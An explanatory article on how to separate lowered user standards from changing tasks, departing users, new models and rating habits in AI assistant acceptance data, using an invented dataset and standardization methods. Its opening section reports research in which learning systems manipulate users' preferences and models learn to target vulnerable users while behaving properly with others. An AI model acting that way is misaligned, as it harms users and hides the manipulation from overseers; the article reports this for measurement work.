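# Separating lowered user standards from changing tasks, departing users and new models in AI assistant usage data

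## What lowered standards would look like, and what else looks the same

Usage records from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot often include signs that a user accepted an answer, such as a thumbs up, a code suggestion the programmer kept, or a conversation that ended without complaint. Analysts use these signs to calculate an acceptance rate, the share of answers that users accept. If the rate rises over several months, users may have lowered their standards and begun accepting answers they would once have rejected. But the rate can also rise because the questions got easier, the mix of users changed or the model improved. Likewise, harder questions, more demanding users or a worse model can lower the rate and hide a real fall in standards.

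GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor, is an early example. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) examined the records of 934,533 users. According to *GitHub*, an ITPro news article on the study, users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months, 32.1% in the next three, and close to 34% in the sixth month. Dohmke and colleagues attribute the rise to learning and growing trust, and elsewhere in the paper to product improvements as well. They may be right, but acceptance would also rise if programmers had stopped minding slightly wrong suggestions. The paper's appendix reports that the growth in accepted suggestions holds in a regression with user fixed effects, which counts only changes within each user. A change in who was using Copilot is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the regression doesn't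 show whether the programmers, their code or Copilot changed.

### Users who become easier to satisfy

The worry about lowered standards is older than chat assistants. It comes from research on recommender systems, which choose the articles, videos or products to show each user. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can raise its score for predicting clicks either by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They added that any system that learns from human feedback could likewise do better by altering people's preferences and "making them easier to satisfy".

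Krueger and colleagues tried the idea on a toy news recommender. In their simulation, seeing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the selection came back less often. One training method, which repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best, reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the make-up of the readership faster. The simulation's rules made these changes possible, so the experiment shows what an algorithm might exploit but is weak evidence about real readers. It is more useful here for separating a change in a given reader's interests from a change in the readership as some people leave and others arrive. Krueger and colleagues noted that when an inflammatory outlet drives its moderate readers away, the recommender's measured performance may improve.

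Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender optimised for long-term engagement gains by moving users towards preferences that are easier to serve. Their evidence, too, came from simulated users, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

Much the same argument applies to assistants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction and has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly but is sincerely content. Her usage records would show only that she accepts more answers than she used to.

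Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they learned to identify those users and behave properly with the rest. Changes in so few users are hard to see in an average. If 2% of users went from accepting 70% of answers to accepting all of them, the overall rate would rise by 0.6 points.

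All of this work relies on reasoning about incentives or on simulations, and none of it shows that people who use a real assistant have lowered their standards. Standards could also slip through habit or tiredness, without any incentive. An analyst therefore has to establish whether standards have slipped before asking why.

### A threshold model

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, offer a simple way to state the problem. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and their voters in fact grew harsher over time. Their model of a vote carries over easily to an assistant that gives one answer at a time. Let *q* be the quality of an answer as the user perceives it. Let *r* be the user's standard, also called the acceptance threshold: the quality an answer must reach before that user accepts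 it. The user accepts when

*q* ≥ *r*

and otherwise rejects. For Chen and colleagues, perceived quality depends on the answer, the task and how closely the person scrutinises the answer. With an assistant, the answer in turn depends on the model and on how well the user put the request. So *q* moves with the task, the model, the prompting and the checking. Only *r* is the standard, and standard lowering means a fall in *r* for the same user over time.

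Suppose a user asks for summaries of reports, judges the quality of each from 0 to 100, and accepts those that score at least 60. If her threshold falls to 55, she also accepts summaries that score at least 55 but less than 60. If 2 in every 100 summaries fall in that range, her acceptance rate rises by 2 percentage points. If none do, perhaps because nearly all score above 80, the rate stays the same. The same fall in standards can therefore have a large effect on the acceptance rate or none, depending on how many answers score between the old and new thresholds. On easy tasks there may be few such answers, so a flat rate is weak evidence that standards have held.

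What an analyst wants to know is the change in the standard of named users, on named tasks, for answers of fixed quality. Nobody can read *r* off a log, so in practice the measure has to go through acceptance. Take a set of answers whose perceived quality, *q\**, stays the same throughout, and compare the same users at two dates:

change sought = (share of answers with *q\** ≥ *r* in month 7) − (share with *q\** ≥ *r* in month 1)

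The comparison must follow the same users because someone who joined in month 5 has no earlier standard to compare with. The tasks need naming because people may relax about birthday messages while growing stricter about contracts, and the two changes could cancel out in an average. Answer quality must be held fixed because better answers would otherwise look like lower standards. Scores can also diverge from quality. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback rose sharply with no matching improvement in the work.

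A positive change isn't necessarily bad. Someone who used to reject every draft with a clumsy sentence may have realized that fixing the sentence is quicker.

### What else moves the acceptance rate

A confound is anything other than lowered standards that produces or cancels the pattern an analyst is looking for. Some confounds change the answers people see, or how they see them. Others change only which people and tasks are included in the average. A composition effect is a shift in the average that happens this way, even though no person or task in it has changed.

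The first alternative explanation is a change in the task mix, meaning the shares of different kinds and difficulties of task among all conversations in a period. If people bring easier tasks, acceptance rises even if nobody's standards change. If they bring harder ones, acceptance falls, which can hide a real lowering of standards. Task mixes have shifted in both directions. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, found that between November 2025 and February 2026 coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on its consumer site while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, with more simple questions about sports results and the weather. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks between April and September 2024, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

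The Bing shift toward complex tasks would hide lowered standards if the assistant did worse on those tasks, but that is not always the case. Hicke and Tomlinson also examined WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where the least active users completed 94.4% of their text-generation tasks but only 85.8% of their factual lookups. Guesses about difficulty are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often people accept answers to each kind of task.

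The mix of users also changes between periods. Stayers are users who appear in both the earlier and the later period, entrants appear only in the later one, and leavers only in the earlier one. Entrants raise the acceptance rate if they are easy to please and lower it if they are demanding. Heavy users can also shift the rate, even when nobody new arrives, because a person with 100 conversations a month counts ten times as much in the average as a person with ten. If the heavy users are the demanding ones, their extra activity lowers the rate and may hide a fall in standards.

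The Bing Copilot study shows that the arrival of new users can look like existing users learning. Over six months, the population as a whole completed more tasks and wrote more complex messages. When Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 individual users, they found that the population-level changes were about three times as large as the changes within users, and they traced the gap to new users who behaved differently from the start. The most active users were also already completing more of their tasks in their earliest conversations. A language model judged whether tasks were complete, and human annotators agreed with it only loosely, so the finding applies to acceptance only by analogy.

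Attrition, the loss of users from the data, can also look like lowered standards. If people with high standards give up on the assistant, the remaining users will look more accepting than the earlier group did. Attrition can also make users look less accepting, for example if satisfied students leave at the end of term. Anthropic met this problem when it compared users by tenure, the time since a user signed up. In one week of February 2026, conversations of people with at least six months' tenure succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those of newer users, as judged by Claude. The gap shrank to about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about 4 points with controls for model, country and type of use.

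Anthropic finds learning by experience an intriguing explanation, but acknowledges that early adopters are self-selected and that the sample is missing people who signed up a year earlier and then stopped. A single week's data can also show only how cohorts (groups of users who started in the same period) differ, not how any one user has changed.

A better new model raises perceived quality for everyone who gets it, often within days, and acceptance rises too. A release that refuses more requests or writes worse code lowers both, and could almost exactly offset the effect of a fall in standards. A product can also change while keeping the same name. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work that compared the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023 with its successor three months later and found marked differences in how the two handled the same tasks.

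Better prompting is harder to distinguish from lowered standards because it grows with practice, as lowered standards might. A user learns to paste in the relevant file or to say who the letter is for, the same model gives a better answer, and the user accepts it by the same standard as before. Practice can also make people terse. If a user writes a vague request and accepts a vague reply they would once have rejected, both their prompting and their standards have slipped, but the acceptance rate may not change.

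Less checking most closely resembles lowered standards. A user who skims an answer misses its flaws, so *q* rises while *r* stays the same. The user would still reject the answer if shown the flaw. Chen and colleagues concede that a vote cannot distinguish a changed threshold from changed scrutiny. The same is true of a thumbs up or a kept suggestion. Users can also get better at spotting flaws with experience. They then reject more answers, which can hide that they have become more forgiving of each flaw.

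Users sometimes change how they check an assistant's work without clearly checking less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with about 5% for new users. More blanket approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean less oversight, although these figures cover permission to act rather than judgments of finished answers.

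### An invented dataset

This example uses invented numbers because nobody knows the true change in standards in real records, which makes it hard to tell whether an adjustment has worked. Suppose an assistant has 800,000 users in month 1, half of them strict and half lenient. Each has ten conversations a month, five on easy tasks and five on hard ones. Strict users accept 80% of answers to easy tasks and 40% to hard ones, or 60% overall. Lenient users accept 90% and 60%, or 75% overall. The acceptance rate across all users is 67.5%.

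By month 7, 200,000 strict users have left and 400,000 lenient users have joined. Easy tasks now make up 80% of every user's conversations. A new model has raised acceptance by 4 percentage points for every type of user and task. The 600,000 users who stayed have also lowered their standards, which adds another 2 points to their acceptance of each kind of task. Every user still has ten conversations a month. Nobody's prompting or checking has changed, although an analyst with only the records could not know that.

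| Users | Number in month 1 | Number in month 7 | Month 1: easy / hard | Month 7: easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict stayers | 200,000 | 200,000 | 80% / 40% | 86% / 46% |
| Strict leavers | 200,000 | none | 80% / 40% | – |
| Lenient stayers | 400,000 | 400,000 | 90% / 60% | 96% / 66% |
| Lenient entrants | none | 400,000 | – | 94% / 64% |

With four easy tasks to every hard one, strict stayers now accept 78% of answers, lenient stayers 90% and entrants 88%. Weighted by their shares of the million users, that gives

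0.2 × 78 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 88 = 86.8%

The acceptance rate has risen by 19.3 points. The effect to be measured is the 2-point increase that lowered standards cause among stayers, with tasks and model held constant. This effect adds 1.2 points to the overall rise because stayers account for only 60% of the conversations in month 7. The new model adds 4 points, and changes in who uses the assistant and what they ask of it add the other 14.1. Attributing the whole rise to lowered standards would overstate the 2-point effect nearly tenfold.

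The example can also be reversed. Suppose the original 800,000 users keep the old model, everyone's standards fall by enough to add the same 2 points to the acceptance rate, and easy tasks fall from 50% to 40% of conversations. The harder mix alone would lower the acceptance rate from 67.5% to 64%, and the lowered standards would raise it to 66%. The overall rate would still be 1.5 points lower than before, and an analyst who looked only at that rate would report that users had become harder to please.

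## Choosing the records and finding out who is missing from them

In the invented dataset, each conversation includes a label for whether the user accepted or rejected the answer. Real logs don't have this label, so an analyst has to choose a measure to stand in for acceptance. Each candidate measure can rise or fall even when every user's standards stay the same.

| Signal | What it records | How it can change while standards don't |
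|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The verdict of a user who chose to rate | Dissatisfied users stop bothering to rate |
| Kept or copied output | The user took the text away | People copy answers in order to check or rewrite them elsewhere |
| Edits | How far the final text departs from the answer | Users move their editing to a program outside the log |
| Retries | The user asked for another version | Users learn to request several versions and choose among them |
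| Complaints in the text | The user objected in words | Clearer requests leave less to correct |
| Success graded by a model | Another model's opinion of the answer | The grading model or its instructions change |

### What users' own behaviour records

Ratings are the most direct record of users' judgments, but few people give them. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 professional developers used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks and rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Reported rates vary widely across products, partly because some studies count users and others count turns. According to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), 1–3% of users leave thumbs feedback. In the chatbot deployment behind *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of users did. Those ratings were informative,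 since crowdworkers who read the messages judged the liked ones good more often than the rest and the disliked ones much less often.

Kept output works well as a signal in autocomplete, where a programmer either takes a suggestion or keeps typing. Nam and colleagues point out that it works less well for chat assistants, because chat users don't necessarily accept anything. A user who closes the window may have read an explanation and acted on it, or may have left in disgust. If the analyst counts every conversation that ends without complaint as acceptance, users who used to argue but now give up will raise the acceptance rate.

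Follow-up messages are more plentiful than ratings. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the tone of these messages and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns. In a checked sample, the labels matched human judgment 75% of the time. However, most of the signals were negative, and a third of the conversations had only one user message and so no follow-up. The model also tended to label pasted error messages as anger until the researchers stripped them out.

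*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from using this kind of feedback to improve models. The feedback is hard to interpret partly because a complaint may concern something the user never asked for. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected objections and corrections from real chats and had a model judge whether each would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would. In their example of one that would not, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Once that user learns to mention this at the start, the complaints stop, even though the user's standards haven't changed.

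Developers often want a signal that predicts whether people will keep using the product, which is different from acceptance. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tried several signals from a live chat product but used only two to select training data: a thumbs up, and whether the user continued the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system trained on heart reactions, chosen partly because they correlate with long-term satisfaction. In a work assistant, continuing can mean that the user has not accepted the answer. In the Google data, conversations with negative sentiment ran to about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones.

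### Grades from another model

A language model can grade every conversation, including the many that nobody rated. Anthropic used Claude this way to compare newer and longer-standing users. But each grade is the model's judgment, which may not reflect what the user cared about.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how far the two can differ. They collected answers that users had objected to and had a model revise each answer twice, once with the objection in view and once without it. They kept the cases where only the revision made with the objection fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the request and both revisions, chose the one with the fix in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions and in 54% when a small one had. In the rest, it chose the other revision or called a tie.

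Those two figures are rough, because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and human annotators agreed with it only weakly on real conversations. They agreed with it well in a second test, where the researchers had planted the errors. In that test, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one, so a grader can easily miss the one thing a user asked for. People find grading hard too. Hicke and Tomlinson's two annotators agreed on whether a task was complete in only 62% of the conversations they checked.

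Even when a grader and users' ratings agree, the same confound may be moving both. In a passage quoted by National Review, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT reports that requests for information or advice scored higher than other messages, both with a satisfaction classifier and in direct feedback. These requests were also growing faster than requests to carry out a task. That change in the mix of requests would by itself raise both measures. It may partly explain why, by mid-2025, the classifier found more than four good interactions for every bad one, as summarised in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

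### Who gives ratings

Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, noted that people don't choose at random which items to rate. The same is true of answers from an assistant, and a little algebra shows what this does to a trend. Let *a* be the acceptance rate, *u* the chance that a user rates an answer they accepted, and *d* the chance that they rate one they rejected. If every thumb matches the user's verdict, then

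thumbs up ÷ thumbs down = [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × [*u* ÷ *d*]

An analyst who has only the ratings sees the left-hand side, and can't tell whether acceptance has changed or the habit of rating has.

Suppose users in the invented dataset rate 1% of the answers they accept and 3% of those they reject. In month 1 they accept 67.5% of answers, but only 41% of their ratings are thumbs up. If they tire of complaining and rate only 2% of rejected answers, the thumbs-up share rises to 51% even though acceptance hasn't changed. If their rating habits stay fixed instead, and acceptance truly rises to 86.8%, the thumbs-up share goes from 41% to 69%. That is a rise of 28 points, while acceptance rose by only 19. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down avoids this exaggeration, since it roughly triples, as does the ratio of accepted to rejected answers. But the two ratios grow by the same factor only because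 *u* ÷ *d*, the ratio of the two rating rates, stayed constant.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Who's in Charge?*, which studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user hands moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. They call this disempowerment potential. It is closely related to lowered standards, since users in such conversations often accepted the assistant's verdicts without question. The share of conversations flagged for it rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

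Sharma and colleagues declined to name a single cause for the rise in flagged conversations. These conversations became more common even within the riskiest subjects, such as relationships and mental health, so the growth in those subjects' share of the sample can't fully explain the rise. The timing fitted the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, whereas a release alone should have produced a sudden jump. Signs of vulnerability in users also increased. Sharma and colleagues doubted that people's lives had become that much harder, and thought users might have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or that different users might now be giving the ratings.

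The share of software conversations fell, and Sharma and colleagues suggest better models as a possible reason. As models improve, fewer people have a basic failure to complain about, so other conversations make up more of the rated sample. This matters to anyone who tracks ratings, because the rates can change even when the remaining users behave as before. For example, a sample might contain 1,000 ratings, 750 up and 250 down, with 45 flagged conversations among them. If a better model spares 100 users a failure they would have complained about, and those users rate nothing, the thumbs-up share rises from 75% to 83% and the flagged share from 4.5% to 5%.

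The real thumbs-up share rose by a similar amount, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. By the formula above, a fall of about 40% in *d* relative to *u* would produce the whole rise without any change in acceptance. The sample can't show whether this happened, because Sharma and colleagues drew about 42,857 ratings from every full month, regardless of how many ratings users had given. Sorting the ratings by subject doesn't show it either, because complaints about basic failures can also become rarer within health or finance, which would raise the flagged share there.

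An analyst with the full logs can count thumbs up and thumbs down separately per 1,000 conversations. If thumbs down become rarer while thumbs up hold steady, either the assistant is failing less often or users are reporting fewer of its failures. A random sample of unrated conversations can help distinguish the two. If retries and objections are as common there as before, users are probably just rating failures less often.

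### Donated and shared conversations

Researchers outside AI companies often rely on donated chat histories, which can follow one person for years, but donors are not typical users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 825,000 exchanges from 300 donors, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of the 2.6 million users in WildChat, a public chat collection, would have met those conditions. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) set no such minimum for their 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but they recruited active ChatGPT users from a site for paid online tasks. They warn that their results describe digitally literate people willing to share their history for money.

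Both studies collected chat histories after the fact, so even the conversations from 2023 come from people who were still using ChatGPT when the researchers recruited them in 2025 or later. Anyone who quit out of dissatisfaction before then is missing from every month of the data. This matters little for studying how the people who stayed changed, but the data can't show what all users were like in 2023.

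Few studies can compare people who donate their chat logs with people who decline. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a 2026 article in Nature Human Behaviour, does so for users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. The comparison is possible because everyone in the study answered a survey, though only 237 people donated their logs. Donors had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves, reported lower well-being and were more often single. They also used the service less intensively, with each extra point on the intensity scale associated with about 43% lower odds of donating. One sentence in the supplement describes donors as the more intensive users, but the regression table and its caption both show the opposite.

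The researchers adjusted for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates each person's chance of donating, then uses that estimate to correct the analysis of those who did donate. The correction is only as good as the estimate, which used tenure, gender, age and relationship status but left out intensity, one of the clearest differences between donors and non-donors. The survey also had no question about how good an answer had to be before a person accepted it, so the two groups could differ in their standards without the researchers knowing.

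Publicly shared chats bring another kind of selection. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered the 142,808 conversations in *SHARECHAT* from links that users had chosen to publish. People may publish the answers that impressed or amused them, so an acceptance rate from such a collection is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Filling a gap in one source with another, for example by using WildChat for the early months and donated histories for the later ones, is risky because a trend that crosses from one to the other may reflect the change of source, even after careful matching. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's side of it. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. When they matched pairs of collections on topic, purpose,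 length and the way users followed up, the classifier still identified the right one of the two 75–83% of the time, 3 to 6 points less than before matching.

### Deciding who counts as one user

A lowering of standards is a change within one person, so the records have to show which conversations came from the same person. Hicke and Tomlinson could link Bing Copilot conversations by account logins and cookies. For WildChat they had only hashed network addresses, which are scrambled codes for users' internet connections. They discarded addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses, but those accounted for 677,000 conversations. They still treat their results for individual WildChat users with caution.

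A person who chats from home and from work may be counted as two users, and everyone in an office may be counted as one. If different colleagues send most of the office's chats in month 1 and month 7, an analyst could mistake the difference between them for a change in one person's standards. Shared accounts have the same problem, as Koren pointed out in 2009 about Netflix households.

Broken links also distort the counts of who stayed and who left. Suppose a tenth of the 600,000 stayers in the invented dataset change devices and get new identifiers. The analyst then sees 540,000 stayers, 260,000 leavers and 460,000 entrants, instead of the true 600,000, 200,000 and 400,000. The 60,000 false entrants have lowered their standards like the other stayers, but the analyst can't see the change because their earlier records are not linked to their new identifiers.

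### When the buttons or the grader change

The meaning of a rating can change over time. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) analysed more than 100 million film ratings from about half a million Netflix customers. Early in 2004, the average rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. So many people are unlikely to have become more generous at once independently, but a change to the site, such as new wording beside the stars, could affect them all. The paper also describes a slower change that causes no jump. A customer who once gave three stars to a film they felt neutral about may later use three stars to show dissatisfaction.

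The company behind an assistant can itself cause a jump in ratings by moving the thumbs buttons or by changing the question from "Is this correct?" to "Did this help?" Asking more often can bring in extra ratings, but it may also reduce satisfaction itself, as earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* suggests. The cleanest way to change the buttons is to show the new ones to a random half of users for a few weeks and measure their effect by comparing the two halves' ratings.

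Replacing the grading model has a similar effect. A stricter grader lowers the success rate in the month it is introduced, even if users notice no difference. Grading every month with the same version, as Sharma and colleagues did with their classifier, prevents this. If the version has to change, the old conversations need to be regraded.

A fixed grader can become less reliable as the conversations change. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model as a judge, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix unaided, but 72.2% on problems it had needed feedback to fix. If users bring harder problems each month, the same grader may make more mistakes. Comparing its grades with human judgments of a few hundred conversations from each period would show whether that is happening.

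### What to log from the start

Some of these problems have no remedy once the data is in, because nobody wrote down the fact that would have settled the question. Five fields are worth recording from the first day:

- The exact model version behind each answer. A product name isn't enough. Of the five platforms that Yan and colleagues covered, only ChatGPT's shared pages gave the version.
- A task label made from the user's prompt alone. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled topics from the first five exchanges, including the assistant's replies. That is reasonable for describing use, but in a study of change a new model could alter the label by answering differently.
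- The date each user signed up. Hicke and Tomlinson lacked it, so they counted people as new if they hadn't appeared in the previous three months of data. Someone back from a longer break would pass as a beginner.
- Every day on which the user was active, whether or not they rated anything. Without this, a person who has stopped rating looks the same as a person who has left.
- Whether the product invited feedback, with the wording it used, including the invitations that users ignored. The analyst can then work out what share of invited users responded, and keep ratings that people volunteered apart from those the product asked for.

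## Adjusting for a changed mix of tasks

In the invented dataset, easy tasks grow from half of all conversations in month 1 to four-fifths in month 7. The simplest way to remove this shift's effect on the acceptance rate is to stratify, comparing easy tasks only with easy tasks and hard tasks only with hard ones.

| Tasks | Share, month 1 | Share, month 7 | Accepted, month 1 | Accepted, month 7 | Change |
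|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 80% | 85% | 93.2% | +8.2 points |
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 50% | 61.2% | +11.2 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | 86.8% | +19.3 points |

The overall rate rose more than the rate in either row because a larger share of conversations now falls in the row with the higher rate. An analyst could report the two changes separately when there are only two kinds of task, but with several hundred she needs a single figure that combines the changes while holding each task's share of conversations constant.

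### Holding the mix still

Demographers have the same trouble with death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if it is the safer place to live at every age. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the U.S. Census Bureau, describes the traditional remedy, direct standardization. The analyst picks one population as the standard and recomputes the other populations' overall rates as if they had its composition. For an assistant, the composition is the task mix:

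standardized acceptance rate = Σ *w* × *a*

Here *a* is the acceptance rate for one kind of task in the month being studied, *w* is that kind's share of the standard mix, and Σ means adding up over all kinds of task. The weights *w* stay the same in every month, so only changes in *a* can move the result. With month 1 as the standard, the rate for month 7 becomes

0.5 × 93.2 + 0.5 × 61.2 = 77.2%

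Adjusting for the changed mix of tasks shrinks the rise from 19.3 points to 9.7. Of those 9.7 points, the new model accounts for 4 and lowered standards for only 1.2. The other 4.5 come from lenient users replacing strict ones, an effect that no adjustment for tasks can remove.

The result depends somewhat on which month's task mix the analyst uses. With month 7's mix instead, month 1's rate becomes 78% and the rise is 8.8 points. Month 1's mix shows how acceptance would have changed if people had kept bringing the same tasks, while month 7's mix shows what the acceptance rate would have been in month 1 with month 7's tasks. Month 1's mix is usually better for studying user standards, because it is set at the outset and the same weights can be used for every later month. The analyst should choose the mix before seeing the results.

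### Splitting the rise into two parts

Standardization gives the rise that remains when the mix is held fixed. Subtracting this from the total rise gives a rough estimate of the mix's contribution, 19.3 − 9.7 = 9.6 points. Applying month 7's mix to month 1's acceptance rates instead gives 78 − 67.5 = 10.5 points.

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way around this in 1955, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out in modern notation. Her method favours neither period and uses the average of the two. Let *s* and *a* be a kind of task's share and acceptance rate in month 1, and *s′* and *a′* the same in month 7. Then

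part due to mix = Σ (*s′* − *s*) × (*a* + *a′*) ÷ 2

part due to rates = Σ (*a′* − *a*) × (*s* + *s′*) ÷ 2

and the two parts always add up to the whole change. In the invented dataset, easy tasks gain 30 points of share and hard tasks lose 30. Average acceptance over the two months is 89.1% for easy tasks and 55.6% for hard ones, so the mix contributes

0.3 × 89.1 − 0.3 × 55.6 = 10.05 points

The average mix is 65% easy and 35% hard, so the rates contribute

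0.65 × 8.2 + 0.35 × 11.2 = 9.25 points

Changes in acceptance rates account for 9.7 points under standardization and 9.25 under Kitagawa's method. The results differ because acceptance rose more on hard tasks than on easy ones, and standardization gives hard tasks more weight. It uses month 1's mix, in which they make up 50% of tasks, while Kitagawa's method uses the average mix, in which they make up 35%.

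Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which reports the interaction between rates and mix separately. The change in rates contributes 9.7 points at month 1's mix, the change in mix contributes 10.5 points at month 1's rates, and the interaction subtracts 0.9 points because acceptance rose more on the tasks that lost share. The two-part method divides the −0.9 equally between the rates and the mix. If acceptance had risen by the same amount on both kinds of task, the interaction would be zero and all the methods would give the same result.

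The plain standardized rate is easier to use for tracking standards month by month. Kitagawa's weights depend on the two months being compared, so her figures for months 1 to 4 and months 4 to 7 use different task mixes. Her split is better for explaining a single rise to someone who has seen only the headline figure. If the analyst also adjusts for users and models, the sizes of the parts can depend on the order of the adjustments.

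Both methods need only a table of shares and rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that this lets researchers work on data too private to release person by person. An outsider could decompose a company's published table in this way, although a table that doesn't track individual users can't show whether any given person changed. Oaxaca and Sierminska also show that Kitagawa's split is a special case of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a regression method that economists use to study wage gaps. The two give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, every explanatory variable is a set of categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one.

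A decomposition also differs from an ordinary regression in that it measures how much a factor contributed to a change in an outcome, rather than how well the factor predicts the outcome. In an example from the U.S. Census Bureau's summary of the manual, race may help a great deal to predict whether a person in America is poor, yet a change in the country's racial make-up may explain almost none of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Likewise, task difficulty can be the best predictor of whether a user accepts an answer and still explain none of a trend in acceptance if the share of hard tasks has stayed the same.

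Anthropic (2026) made such a split on real data in its June 2026 index report, which rated how much decision-making users left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, another Claude product. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and one-third from the different mix of things they asked the products to make.

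### A flat average can hide a change

So far the mix has exaggerated the rise. It can just as easily hide one. Take a lenient user who accepts 90% of answers to easy tasks and 60% to hard ones in month 1, with five conversations of each kind, so that his average is 75%. By month 7 he accepts 96% and 66%, like the lenient stayers in the dataset, but unlike them he has moved to harder work, and 70% of his tasks are now hard. His average is

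0.3 × 96 + 0.7 × 66 = 75%

His overall acceptance rate has not changed, though he now accepts both kinds of answer more readily. If the mix is held at half and half, his rate rises from 75% to 81%. Kitagawa's method gives +6 points for the change in rates and −6 for the change in mix.

The same adjustment works on the reversed example, in which everyone's standards fell, the tasks grew harder and the overall rate dropped by 1.5 points. With the mix held at half easy, the rate rises from 67.5% to 69.5%, exactly the 2 points due to lower standards. The adjustment isolates their effect because that example had no new model and no change of users. For the lenient user, however, 4 of the 6 points come from the new model. Adjusting for tasks can show that something else changed, but it can't identify what.

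### The Anthropic Economic Index of March 2026

The mix of tasks can change within a few months. In March 2026 Anthropic compared Claude conversations from one week in February with a week from the previous November. Claude sorted them by purpose and matched them to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Besides the 7-point fall in coursework and the matching growth in personal use, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on the consumer site. Work's share barely changed, from 46% to 45%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

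The tasks also became slightly simpler by most of Anthropic's measures. The schooling needed to understand the average request fell from 12.2 years to 11.9, and the US wage for the average task fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. The exception was that Claude judged people a little less able to do the tasks without AI.

Anthropic attributes the shift to factors that have little to do with how users judged the answers. Coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on a break, but by only 5 where term was under way. Coding was moving from the consumer site to Anthropic's programming interface, which carries Claude Code's traffic. The February week also coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. An analyst who saw acceptance rise over the same three months would have to account for all of these changes before attributing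 the rise to lower standards.

In Anthropic's January 2026 report, Claude graded its own success at 78% for help with everyday personal life and 61% for software development. If 7% of all conversations moved from software development to everyday personal life, average success would rise by about 1.2 points. That is small compared with the mix effect in the invented dataset, where the change in tasks is deliberately drastic, but it is more than half the size of the 2-point effect the analyst is looking for.

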